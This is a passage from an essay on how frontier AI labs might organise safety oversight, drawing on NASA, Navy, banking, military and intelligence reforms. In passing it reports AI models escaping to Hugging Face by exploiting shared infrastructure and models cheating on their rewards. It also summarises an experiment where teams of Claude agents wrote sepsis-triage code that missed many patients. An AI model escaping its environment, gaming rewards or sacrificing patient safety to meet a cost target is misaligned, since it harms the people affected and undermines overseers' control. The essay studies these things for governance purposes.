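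In its agency-wide response, NASA listed its safety and engineering organisations' lack of authority and independence as a problem to correct. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had warned that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted" and that vigilance after an accident would fade, so it wanted NASA to change the organisation while people still remembered Columbia.

According to BTW Media, a secondary source, NASA created independent engineering capacity, gave its mission managers more structured training and flew the shuttle Discovery in July 2005. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. Discovery then shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank, and NASA paused again to redesign it. The independent engineers evidently hadn't removed the original hazard, though they may have helped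 NASA take it more seriously.

The shuttle flew too rarely after the reforms for its safety record to show how much they helped. If a spacecraft has a 2% chance of a fatal accident on each flight, it has about a 67% chance of completing 20 flights safely without any reform. Even a perfect record over 20 flights would therefore be weak evidence that a reform had worked.

NASA has also moved its standing review boards, the independent panels that examine a project at set points in its life, closer to the people who run its missions. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) checked how the boards worked on 30 selected programmes and projects, and surveyed board members and the managers they reviewed. It found that decentralising the boards had left a gap in agency-level oversight and had given the mission directorates, which run the programmes, a role that could create a conflict of interest.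 The boards are separate from the technical authority, but both could lose their independence in the same way. An administrator can make such a change for good practical reasons, long after people have forgotten why the reviewers were separate.

### What the Starliner flight revealed

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft took two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA sent Starliner back empty that September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

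The team that investigated the flight for NASA found organisational faults much like those of 2003. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the team drew on 66 interviews with staff, from line engineers to senior managers. Some interviewees felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One person compared arguing against the optimists to pushing a rock uphill. Before the launch, NASA had accepted the risk of thruster failures without resolving doubts about whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

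Schedule pressure had also returned. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. According to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". When a launch is always a few months away, reviewers have less time to ask for another test, and any test they ask for can look like the cause of the next delay.

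While the Starliner astronauts were at the space station, nobody was sure who would decide how they came home. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists overlapping roles among NASA's commercial crew programme, its space station programme and Boeing. The mission management team published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case the decision was made there.

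NASA never declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the Starliner flight. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after the 1967 fire, thought this simple step would have helped. The panel, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, saw a "diffusion of safety accountability" that left staff confused about who could decide and who owned the risk. It recommended that NASA make such declarations mandatory. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. Starliner illustrates why that power matters, because the people running a mission have a reason to put off a declaration if it changes who is in charge.

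The investigation is only indirect evidence about the technical authority. The criticism in published accounts of its findings is mainly of the commercial crew programme, Boeing and NASA's senior leaders. However, according to NASA, the advisory panel named technical authority, staffing, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft among the linked causes of the agency's biggest challenges. NASA had bought Starliner flights as a service and limited its involvement while Boeing designed the vehicle, so NASA's engineers lacked data they needed to judge the spacecraft. Better reporting lines inside NASA couldn't have given them that data.

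In one respect, though, NASA did better than in 2003. It took the cautious option and brought Starliner back without its crew, despite pressure from people who wanted the capsule to succeed. The choice looks wise in hindsight, because another thruster failed during the descent, leaving only one to control rotation around one of the capsule's axes. If that thruster had also failed with a crew on board, they would have died.

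NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The losses of Challenger and Columbia are in that category, but so is any accident that causes more than $2 million of damage, so the label alone is weak evidence of how close the crew came to disaster. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (June 2026) reported that NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings and that the next flight, without a crew, could be up to a year away.

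### Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

The US Navy lost the nuclear submarine Thresher with everyone aboard in 1963. Two months later it began SUBSAFE, a certification programme meant to keep water out of submarines and help them surface if water gets in. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until independent inspectors had recertified it.

SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. Programme managers deliver submarines and have to watch cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the safety requirements. A third organisation checks that each submarine and the people who manage its construction comply with them. A programme manager who wants an exception needs approval from both other groups. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few exceptions, while NASA waived its requirements more easily.

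The second approval is useful only if the second group makes its own judgement. Suppose the Navy receives 100 dangerous requests for exceptions, and each group would recognise 80% of them. The groups will approve about four if they judge independently, but 20 if the second signs whatever the first approves. A lab that wants two signatures on an exception should therefore give each signatory enough time and information to refuse.

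The results since then are encouraging. The Navy lost a second nuclear submarine, Scorpion, in 1968, but the Board named none lost in the 35 years between that loss and its own report. At the 1960s rate, the Navy would have lost about seven more, so luck is an unlikely explanation. SUBSAFE is one possible explanation, but the Navy also trained its people extensively on the two accidents and drew on methods from its nuclear reactor programme. Newer submarines may also have been safer by design.

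Scorpion sank five years after SUBSAFE began. Its loss counts against the programme only if the Navy had already recertified the submarine and it sank because of a fault that SUBSAFE was meant to catch. The Board's comparison with NASA doesn't settle either point.

The Navy's reactor programme, which the Board also studied, goes further by making its technical authority itself responsible for safety, so engineers can't leave it to a separate safety department. The director serves at least eight years, long enough to see how earlier decisions turned out, and staff record the reason for every technical requirement. The Board counted more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A frontier lab could easily record the reasons for its own requirements. When a new manager asks to drop a test because every model has passed it, reviewers could check what the test was for.

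### Comparing banks with different risk officers

Banks face a similar problem with lending and trading. A loan officer who earns a bonus for new loans may ignore the risk that borrowers won't repay, so large banks employ a chief risk officer to set or enforce limits. If she reports to the chief executive, her manager is also responsible for the bank's profits, so she can report to the board of directors instead. Regulators in many countries also restrict how banks pay risk staff.

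A bank's risk officer who reports to the board, like a separate safety division in a lab, may hear about a new product too late to change it easily. The directors may also fail to understand her warning. The bank can keep her better informed by letting her attend executive meetings while the board sets her pay and decides whether she keeps her job.

NASA and the Navy are single organisations, but researchers can compare many banks in the same crisis. However, banks choose their own risk officers, and a cautious bank may choose a powerful one because it is cautious. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 4% of their value in a crisis and 50 bold banks each lose 10%, regardless of whom their risk officer reports to. The risk officer reports to the board in 40 of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones. Those 50 banks lose 5.2% on average, while the others lose 8.8%. Reporting to the board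 therefore appears to reduce losses by 3.6 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example.

The error can also go the other way and make a useful reform look harmful. A bank that takes large risks may appoint a strong risk officer because it needs one. Suppose having the risk officer report to the board reduces every bank's loss by two percentage points, but 40 of the bold banks and only ten of the cautious ones choose it. The banks that choose it then have an average loss of 6.8%, against 5.2% for the rest.

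The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, independently verifies that rockets are ready before US Air Force launches. The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these rockets and 14.6% for commercial ones, and credited the corporation's checks with significantly reducing engineering errors. But the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, so the whole gap can't be attributed to independent review.

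Researchers can get a better answer by comparing similar banks, or by following the same banks before and after a regulator changes the reporting line at all of them. They should also check what the risk officers did, because if a bank with a strong risk officer lost less but she never refused a large risk, the reporting line probably wasn't the reason. They should compare profits in good years too, since a bank can avoid losses in a crisis by lending very little beforehand.

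### How far these cases apply to AI labs

Submarine inspectors have an easier task than people who test AI models. A submarine's design is largely fixed by the time it goes to sea, and engineers know many of the ways water can get in. They can write a requirement for a pipe joint and check whether the joint meets it, but nobody can yet write a requirement that would guarantee an AI model never deceives its users. A lab may also retrain a model within weeks, so a test result can become outdated before the reviewer finishes her report.

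An independent authority can make a lab overconfident if it thoroughly checks the wrong thing. If the lab requires models to score below five on a test of hacking skill, the authority can block the launch of a model that scores six, but a model that scores four may still be dangerous. As well as the power to enforce existing limits, the authority's staff need time and computing resources to look for dangers that the current tests don't cover.

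Much of a lab's safety work resembles submarine certification, though. Engineers already know how to isolate a computer from the internet, restrict access to passwords and record what a program does. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face partly by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and a lab can write requirements for such infrastructure and check that they are met before each run. These requirements are probably the best ones to put under a technical authority first. The authority will have to rely more on judgement when it assesses a model's own behaviour.

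Banks have another advantage. Borrowers default every month, so a risk officer can compare last year's forecasts with what happened. Labs have many records of small failures, such as models cheating on their rewards, but hardly any records of the severe events their safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Even a bank's data is a poor guide to rare disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that new financial products before the 2008 crisis gave people a reason and a way to underrate and hide risk. A risk officer looking only at losses from the good years would have seen little of that risk.

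Kroll and colleagues argue that AI labs can learn from older industries, even though AI is new, because organisations building very different technologies fail in similar ways. For example, Boeing told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had key differences that Boeing hadn't explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A lab could make the same mistake by relying on an older model's good record after giving its successor more tools and wider permissions.

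Kroll and colleagues' argument is most convincing about people, because rushed staff, rewards for speed and managers who don't want bad news can cause trouble in a lab as easily as at NASA. It is less helpful for deciding what a technical authority should measure, because the older industries had a clearer idea of what counts as failure. They also set aside speculation about catastrophes from future AI, although such catastrophes are a large part of what some safety teams study.

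They do offer one practical suggestion on measurement, to examine whole systems as well as their parts. The shuttle programme had a similar weakness. From 2001 it no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, and no single person or office in its management was responsible for combining the risks. In a lab, whoever combines the specialists' findings on a model should also consider the model's tools, permissions and users.

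### Whether reorganisation can change a culture

Sceptics of such reforms argue that changing an organisation chart can't make people care about safety, and NASA's record gives them plenty of support. The agency reorganised its safety offices after 1967 and again after 1986, yet its safety staff stayed quiet in the meetings about Columbia. Two decades later, people who doubted Starliner struggled to be heard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that a culture can persist through reorganisations and changes of key staff.

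Reorganising can even make matters worse. Staff may stop thinking about safety themselves if a safety department signs off on their work. Extra layers of review also make an organisation more complicated, and the Board, drawing on normal accident theory, warned that this complexity can itself cause failures. The overlapping roles during the Starliner flight are an example. In a lab with embedded safety staff, a review unit, an advisory group and a board committee, each could easily expect another to stop a launch.

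Yet NASA's early reforms were a poor test of independence, because the programmes kept control of funding and waivers. The Board considered recommending better procedures and training without a new structure, but decided that changing the structure had the best chance of success.

Its reasoning is clearest in the request for pictures of Columbia. The engineers were already worried, so they needed someone who could order the pictures without weighing the effect on the schedule, not a better attitude to safety. If an independent authority had decided what counted as an anomaly, their request would have gone to people with less reason to refuse it. Those people might still have refused, since most of NASA believed foam was harmless, but the managers' confidence alone wouldn't have decided the matter.

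Reporting lines may also shape culture over time. Engineers are more likely to raise objections if they have seen a colleague's objection lead to a test, and they learn to keep quiet if objections get no response, even when the company officially encourages speaking up. NASA's early reforms could have taught staff to keep quiet, because they added safety offices with little power to act.

Independent authority is weakest when it conflicts with the goals of an organisation's top leaders. NASA (2026) acknowledged that its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions about Starliner. Witnesses told investigators that programme managers seemed able to succeed only if Starliner launched. A frontier lab whose leaders are determined to keep up with a competitor could put similar pressure on a technical authority, even one with its own budget. The chief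 executive alone shouldn't be able to waive the authority's requirements, and the board should learn of any attempt to do so before the model's launch.

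## Setting up a central coordination role

An independent authority can stop a training lead from switching off a monitor, but it can't make her give the testers enough notice of a new model. Someone has to plan the training and testing teams' work jointly. The team heads can do this themselves, or the lab can create a coordination role, a post responsible for making separate units work together.

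### Distinct departments and trusted integrators

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, studied how companies in the American chemical, food and packaging industries dealt with changes in technology and markets. They compared how much each company's departments differed and how well the departments worked together. Their definition of differentiation, which *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* quotes, covers both the formal division of labour and how the members of each department behave. For example, researchers may plan for a result in three years while sales staff think about next month.

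The high-performing plastics companies that Lawrence and Lorsch studied had departments that differed greatly and still worked closely together, according to *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, an online summary of the research. The companies relied partly on "integrators", people who linked the departments and whose influence came more from competence and knowledge than from formal position. The summary is second-hand, and a comparison of companies can't show that the integrators caused the success, since a profitable company can more easily hire capable ones. Lawrence and Lorsch's school of thought also holds that the best structure depends on an organisation's circumstances, as the podcast Talking About Organizations explains.

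A frontier lab has good reason to keep its safety and capability staff thinking differently, because a tester who thinks like a launch manager will look less hard for faults. The coordinator should therefore be someone both groups respect, ideally because she has managed a training run and conducted dangerous-capability tests.

A lab with one training project and one safety team hardly needs a coordinator, because the two heads can talk to each other. With six training projects and four safety teams, 24 pairs of project and team may have to agree on chips, access and test dates. The lab can check whether it needs a coordinator by listing last quarter's late handovers and counting how many happened because nobody was in charge of both sides. If most happened because the testers had too few staff, it should hire testers instead.

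An integrator can use their knowledge to settle a disagreement about how to run a test, but that knowledge is less useful when two teams want the same chips and both have good reasons. The American armed forces had this kind of conflict for more than 40 years.

### Rivalry between the armed services

President Roosevelt created the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1942 to bring together the heads of the services. According to *Has It Worked?* (Locher, 2001), the chiefs themselves decided to advise only when they all agreed. When the British suggested using steel for convoy escorts and landing craft instead of battleships, the chiefs seemed to be three to one in favour. Admiral King replied that the Joint Chiefs didn't vote on matters that involved the Navy's interests.

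A unanimity rule weakens advice even when everybody is fairly reasonable. If each of four services would accept 80% of useful proposals, and they judge independently, only 41% will survive. To get more through, staff have to remove anything a service might object to. The chiefs eventually got a Chairman, but he had no deputy and no staff of his own (McInnis, 2016, *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*).

The unified commanders, who were supposed to lead the forces of all services in a region, were also weak. A 1958 law gave them full operational command, but the services never complied. Each service kept its own senior officer under the unified commander, and these officers often put orders from their service's headquarters first.

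In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue 53 hostages in Iran. The units came from different services, had trained separately, and first met at a desert landing site called Desert One. Their radios were incompatible, and the four commanders on the ground had no agreed plan. The force abandoned the mission because too few helicopters still worked. Eight men died during the departure when a helicopter hit a transport plane. Better coordination might not have kept the helicopters working, but the services were largely responsible for the confusion on the ground.

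The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 succeeded despite similar problems. Army units couldn't reach the Navy's ships by radio to arrange air support. Some officers flew to a ship and borrowed a Navy radio, but they lacked the codes to use it. That same month, a bomb killed 241 servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. Investigators found that 31 units had gone to Beirut without their unified commander knowing. McInnis quotes his deputy as saying that the Marines were under the unified command on paper but really worked for the Navy's commander in Europe.

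A lab can easily create the same arrangement. If a tester formally reports to the coordinator but the training lead assigns her work and writes her performance review, she will usually follow the training lead.

### What the Goldwater-Nichols Act changed

General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a congressional committee in February 1982 that he had tried and failed to reform the system from inside. The Navy and Marine Corps fought his proposals, and by the summer of 1983 all five Joint Chiefs opposed reorganisation. Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986 over the Pentagon's objections.

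The act made the Chairman the principal military adviser to the president and the Secretary of Defense. He could consult the service chiefs but no longer needed their agreement. He also gained a deputy, and the Joint Staff now answered to him alone. Orders went from the president and the Secretary of Defense to the unified commanders, so the Chairman did not command the forces. The services continued to train and equip the troops.

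The unified commanders gained much more direct power. They could organise their forces, direct joint training and logistics, choose their headquarters staff and subordinate commanders, and suspend subordinates. The services could no longer move forces into or out of a region without the commander's approval. Congress also changed the promotion rules to give officers a reason to work outside their own service.

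Congress divided coordination between two kinds of post. The Chairman could give honest advice partly because he had no operation of his own to defend. The commander in the field could act without negotiating. A lab could divide coordination similarly, with a coordinator who advises on priorities across all models and one person who has full authority over the joint team preparing a particular model.

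### Whether the Act worked

Chiarelli notes that both supporters and critics of the act credit it with improving joint operations, and cites the invasion of Panama and the 1991 war against Iraq. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded in that war, said the act had given him very clear lines of authority. Colin Powell, then the Chairman, told Congress that the services had become a team.

Schwarzkopf and Powell both held posts that the act had strengthened, so they weren't neutral. The improvement may also have had other causes. Wills (2024), in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?*, attributes the victory over Iraq to the strategy, technology and tactics of the Cold War, and points out that American joint forces haven't fought an equally strong opponent since. The evidence on the chain of command is more convincing than the list of victories, because the act changed the chain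 of command directly. An admiral who had overseen operations for the Joint Staff reported that the commander of the relief mission for Iraqi Kurds in 1991 knew exactly whom he worked for, and that Washington no longer called him directly with orders.

Locher graded the act's results in 2001. He had led the Senate staff work behind it, so his low grades are more informative than his high ones. He gave an A for military advice, for the commanders' responsibilities and authority, and for operations. Civilian authority got a B-minus, the management of officers in joint posts a C-plus, and strategy and planning a C. Resource use and general management each got a D.

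Most of the high grades are for areas where Congress gave one person the right to decide or advise alone. Resources got the low grade, and there the services still chose most of what they bought. The Chairman had ten new duties concerning resources, but according to Locher, the council that was meant to take a joint view approved the services' choices. A lab could get the same result if its coordinator writes the plan while the training teams keep control of the chips.

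Critics also argue that the Chairman's new role narrows the military advice political leaders receive. They include John Lehman, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, and Wills, who works for a naval think tank. They have a point, because a president who hears one clear recommendation may not learn that the head of the Navy thinks it is wrong. A lab can reduce this risk by requiring its coordinator to attach the strongest objection to any recommendation she sends the chief executive.

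Wills also blames the act for adding bureaucracy without making weapons cheaper or quicker to buy. McInnis reports criticism that it failed to limit the growth of central staffs. An early critic at the Cato Institute had expected at most some short-term improvements. In the dissertation *Civilian Control, Good Advice and Service Management*, Handy (2005) found that the act's effect on relations between civilians and the military depended heavily on whether they were dealing with personnel, operations or resources. This fits Locher's uneven grades and suggests that a coordinator can succeed at one task while failing at another.

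### The Director of National Intelligence

Congress created another coordinator, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), in 2004, after American intelligence agencies had failed to share information before the attacks of September 2001. The DNI was to lead 16 agencies and advise the president. Previously the head of the CIA had also led the other agencies, and critics thought he concentrated on the CIA.

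The DNI formally had more power than his predecessors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011), he could determine the national intelligence budget and withhold money from an agency that ignored his priorities. He could also move staff between agencies for up to two years, but only with the White House budget office's approval and under procedures agreed with the agencies' heads.

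But most of the agencies belonged to other departments. Before the reform, the Secretary of Defense controlled an estimated 85% of the intelligence budget, and he kept substantial powers over money and administration afterwards. The law also required the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the DNI respected the responsibilities of other departments. In 2007 the DNI, Michael McConnell, complained that the CIA was the only agency he had direct authority over.

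| | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs after 1986 | Unified commander after 1986 | Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Prepares strategic plans within expected budgets | Directs operations, joint training and logistics | Directs the collection and analysis of national intelligence |
| Money | Advises the Secretary of Defense | Relies on the services to equip his forces | Determines the national intelligence budget, but defence keeps much control over its own agencies |
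| People | The Joint Staff answers to him alone | Chooses his staff and subordinate commanders | Has to agree to some senior appointments |
| Disagreements | Can advise without the services' consent | Decides within his command | Can resolve conflicts over requirements, but most agency heads answer to other departments |

Later reviewers disagreed about why the DNI had trouble. In 2007 the Senate's intelligence committee wanted to give him more powers. The House committee approved fewer and was disappointed that he hadn't used his existing powers to direct the agencies more firmly. It also complained that his office hadn't decided whether to coordinate work or carry it out. McConnell conceded that the intelligence leadership hadn't explained the new powers to the agencies in detail.

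The two explanations are hard to separate, because a director who expects to lose a dispute has little reason to start one. In 2010 James Clapper, the fourth DNI, planned to submit the intelligence budget separately from the defence budget, but he dropped the plan after House members objected. Congress did give the DNI some new powers that year, including the right to review failures at individual agencies. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the office's real power would depend partly on whether the director asserted himself and whether the president and Congress backed him.

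By 2026 that backing had become very weak. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026) report in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that the office's authority was at a historic low. In July the acting DNI, Bill Pulte, argued with the CIA's director over how much of some secret documents to publish, then backed down and began deferring to him. Pulte had no experience in national security and held the post for only 40 days, so the episode reflects his own weak position as much as the office's. It still shows that a senior title doesn't settle a dispute when the president relies more on somebody else.

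The DNI's staff were another weakness, since many were on loan from the agencies they were supposed to coordinate. When Pulte removed 51 people in June, 45 went back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. The office had about 2,000 employees at the start of 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026, The Spokesman-Review reported in *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Members of both parties had thought the office too large, so some cuts may have been sensible. But by November the new DNI, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

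The coordinator will also want people on loan from other teams, because they know those teams. But she should have at least a few permanent staff, so that the training lead can't end her work by recalling two engineers in a busy month.

### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

The military and intelligence reforms each happened once, so nobody can rerun them with different powers. Researchers can do this with teams of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and exchange messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same task. Each arrangement ran about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models.

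In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445. With a $1,000 limit, the program could treat only 14.

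Teams generally chose the cheaper side of this trade-off more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more of 28 patients. For two of the other models, the gap was five points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. In another, the researchers told every coder that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem, whoever had caused it. In a third, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, across the five models, for the arrangements the researchers analysed in most detail.

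| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 |
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 |

Sharing responsibility among all the coders didn't close the gap, even though each had permission to fix anything, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The safety lead did much better on average but made no difference with one older model. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably.

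The agents' records suggest why. In ordinary teams, agents less often tested the finished program on real data, so they less often noticed that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. These differences accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made each coder more cautious instead. These percentages are less certain than the improvements, because the researchers assigned the arrangements but could only observe the agents' behaviour, and they relied on another Claude model to classify it.

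Having both the lead and the document again worked best in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, but the gaps were smaller and the explanation fitted less well.

The experiment is weak evidence about people. The agents had no careers, friends or bonuses, so the safety lead risked nothing by changing a colleague's file. A human lead who did that two days before a launch might get a worse performance review for it. All members of a team also ran on the same model, whereas safety and capability staff differ in training and interests. And agents follow their written instructions closely, which may explain why coders kept to their own parts of the program and why one sentence naming a lead changed so much.

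People also tend to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it, so the result is at least plausible for human teams. But the safety lead had both the duty and the power to act, and Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead who had to ask permission, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from each. A lab that names a safety lead for a project should give her both the duty and the power to act.

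### Which powers a lab's coordinator needs

Suppose a training run is ten days late and its lead wants every available chip. The testers need 2,000 of the lab's 100,000 chips for four days to repeat a cyberattack test, and the coordinator has promised the chief executive that they will finish by Friday. If the coordinator can only call meetings, the training lead can attend, agree that the test is important and still keep the chips. The coordinator will then have to explain the delay on Friday. After two or three failures like this, both teams will take their disputes straight to the chief executive and stop telling the coordinator about problems. The lab may then be worse off than without a coordinator, because the chief executive thinks somebody is handling the matter.

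The coordinator first needs to see every team's plans, test dates and chip use without asking permission. This access takes little effort to provide, and she can't use her other powers well without it. She should also be able to call meetings and require attendance from people who can make commitments on behalf of their teams. Each meeting needs an agenda and a named decision-maker to avoid confusion like that around the Starliner flight.

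Shared plans are more useful if no team can change them alone. The coordinator could keep one calendar with the start of each training run, the testing period and the planned launch. A training lead who wants to hand over a model five days late would then need the coordinator's agreement to shorten the tests or move the launch, whereas with separate calendars the testers would lose five days.

If the coordinator controlled all the lab's chips, she would in practice be the head of research and would have to judge which experiments deserve them. A reserve of 5% would give her less power, but she could still give the testers their 2,000 chips on the same day and have 3,000 left. Training leads will ask for the reserve whenever a run is late, so only the chief executive should be able to take it back, and only in writing.

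The coordinator could also help choose the leaders of joint projects, which would give candidates a reason to show that they can work with the other side. But she shouldn't help choose the staff who judge finished models, because she will have planned some of the work they judge.

The coordinator probably saves the most time by settling disputes. Suppose a lab has 40 disputes a year over chips, dates and access, and each delays a team by two days while people wait for the chief executive, for a total of 80 days. If the coordinator settles each in half a day, and the losing side appeals four of them to the chief executive at two more days each, the total falls to 28 days. The coordinator's decisions should take effect at once unless the chief executive suspends them, since otherwise the losing side could delay them just by appealing.

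This power shouldn't extend to deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch. A coordinator naturally looks for a solution both sides can accept, but if one side wants four days of testing and the other wants none, agreeing on two doesn't make the result reliable. She can find the testers chips for a second test, but the reviewers should decide what the result means.

### A vice president, a chief risk officer or a neutral coordinator

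A vice president over both functions already has most of these powers, because both teams report to her. She could settle the dispute over the 2,000 chips within an hour. OpenAI's vice-president post for research and safety is close to this arrangement. But a lab with this arrangement also judges the vice president on the models she delivers, so it needs reviewers who report to someone else.

A chief risk officer could insist that the launch wait for the test, but she would find it harder to provide the chips, which belong to the research side. She would also be a poor coordinator, because she would negotiate a plan with the training lead and later judge the model it produced. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of both jobs, checking whether safety work has enough resources and also approving deployments. A lab with a chief risk officer should let her set requirements and leave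 the daily planning to someone else.

A neutral coordinator who reports to the chief executive has no department of her own to favour. She can give the testers chips from the reserve and move an engineer to a delayed training run without either side concluding that she works for the other. However, her authority depends heavily on the chief executive's support. If he reverses her decisions whenever a training lead complains, she will soon, like the US Director of National Intelligence, have little authority over the groups she is supposed to coordinate.

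For a large lab with many models, the neutral coordinator seems the best of the three options, provided she has a reserve of chips, control of the calendar and the right to settle disputes. A smaller lab may prefer a vice president, because it has fewer disputes and another senior post would take up more of its budget. A chief executive who won't give a coordinator any power over chips or dates should do the job himself, since the teams will bring him their disputes anyway.

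### How long the coordinator should serve

The director of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme serves at least eight years, while none of the first three US Directors of National Intelligence served two. A short term makes it easy to wait for a coordinator to leave. A training lead who dislikes the shared calendar can comply slowly for a year and hope that the next coordinator drops it.

A longer term also lets a coordinator learn from her decisions. Suppose a model takes nine months from plan to release, and the lab needs another six to see how well its safeguards work. A coordinator who serves 16 months, as the third DNI did, will see the full results of only the decisions she made in her first month, while one who serves four years will see those from her first 33 months.

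An eight-year term is too long for most labs, because the work changes quickly and some labs are less than eight years old. The long term is also only one source of the Navy director's authority, because he is responsible for the reactors' safety as well. A coordinator with no control over chips or schedules would have little authority even with a term that long.

A single term of about four years seems a reasonable compromise. If the chief executive could renew it, the coordinator would have a reason to please him in her last year. The lab should be able to remove her earlier for poor work if the board agrees. It should also promise her a suitable job afterwards, outside the teams whose disputes she settled, so that she has no reason to favour a future manager in her final months.

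## Making work in both teams a condition of promotion

A coordinator settles disputes between teams one at a time. A lab can also change what people want before a dispute begins, by requiring them to work in both the safety and the capability teams before they can be promoted to a senior post. The American armed forces have had a similar rule since 1986, and American intelligence agencies copied it about 20 years later. Both call the required work outside one's home unit "joint duty". Labs rarely publish their promotion rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any lab has tried this.

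### How the rule works without daily orders

Suppose a training lead has to lend the testers an engineer for a year. Her best engineer would add 12 units to her project that year, and her weakest would add 4. She sends the weakest because her project would lose less, and the benefit of sending someone better would go to the testers. After a few weak engineers, the testers stop giving visiting engineers important work, and good engineers come to see a year with the testers as wasted.

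If the lab makes that year a condition of promotion, the best engineer will ask to go. Her lead can still refuse, but then the engineer can't be promoted any further and may leave the lab, in which case the project would lose her 12 units every year instead of once. The lead also has a reason to send strong people, because if she sends only weak ones, candidates from other projects will get the senior posts.

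The rule also slowly changes who runs the lab. A research lead who has spent a year repeating dangerous-capability tests knows why testers ask for a model early. If a lab fills 20 of its 100 senior posts each year, it will take at least five years before everyone in those posts has worked in both teams.

However, the rule rewards people for having worked in the other team, not for helping it afterwards. An engineer who has finished her tour may like the testers more and understand their requests better, but she has no new financial reason to agree to them.

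### Title IV of the Goldwater-Nichols Act

According to *Military Personnel* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, each armed service before 1986 assigned its most talented officers to its own key posts and promoted them within its own ranks. Title IV, the part of the Goldwater-Nichols Act on officers' careers, tried to change this. Soriano (1989), in *Title IV*, wrote that the law aimed to put better officers in joint posts and, in the long run, to improve relations between the services.

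Under the main rule, an officer had to complete a full tour in a joint post before becoming a general or an admiral. There were about 9,100 joint posts in 2001, including those on the Joint Staff and in the regional commands. The Secretary of Defense could waive the rule for some scientists, for doctors, lawyers and chaplains, for officers already some way into a joint tour, and for those with enough joint service before 1987. He could also waive it for "the good of the service", a reason that could apply to almost any officer.

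GAO's *Joint Officer Management* gives the original minimum tour as three and a half years for colonels and below and three years for generals and admirals. The Secretary could approve shorter tours only if the average stayed at those levels, so for every colonel who left after two years, another had to stay for five. Officers in critical combat specialties had some exceptions.

The act also required joint education, which the Pentagon divided into two courses. Officers took the first at their own service's college and the second, which lasted at least three months, alongside officers from the other services. In 2001 only a third of the officers in joint posts had completed both. The Pentagon sent about 3,000 officers a year to joint posts but had only about 1,200 places on the second course, and the main college still had 154 empty seats that year. Commands couldn't spare someone for three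 months in the middle of a tour. A former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had refused to send his staff on long courses because he expected the services to send officers before they joined his staff, but the services still didn't.

Finally, Congress set targets for promotion rates, which made it harder for a service to neglect officers who were away. The targets covered majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and their naval equivalents. Each service was to promote officers who had served on the Joint Staff at least as often as those who had served at its own headquarters. The same target applied to "joint specialists", whom the Pentagon designated after joint education and a joint tour. Officers in other joint posts were compared with everyone in their service, which was an easier standard.

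### Promotions under the act

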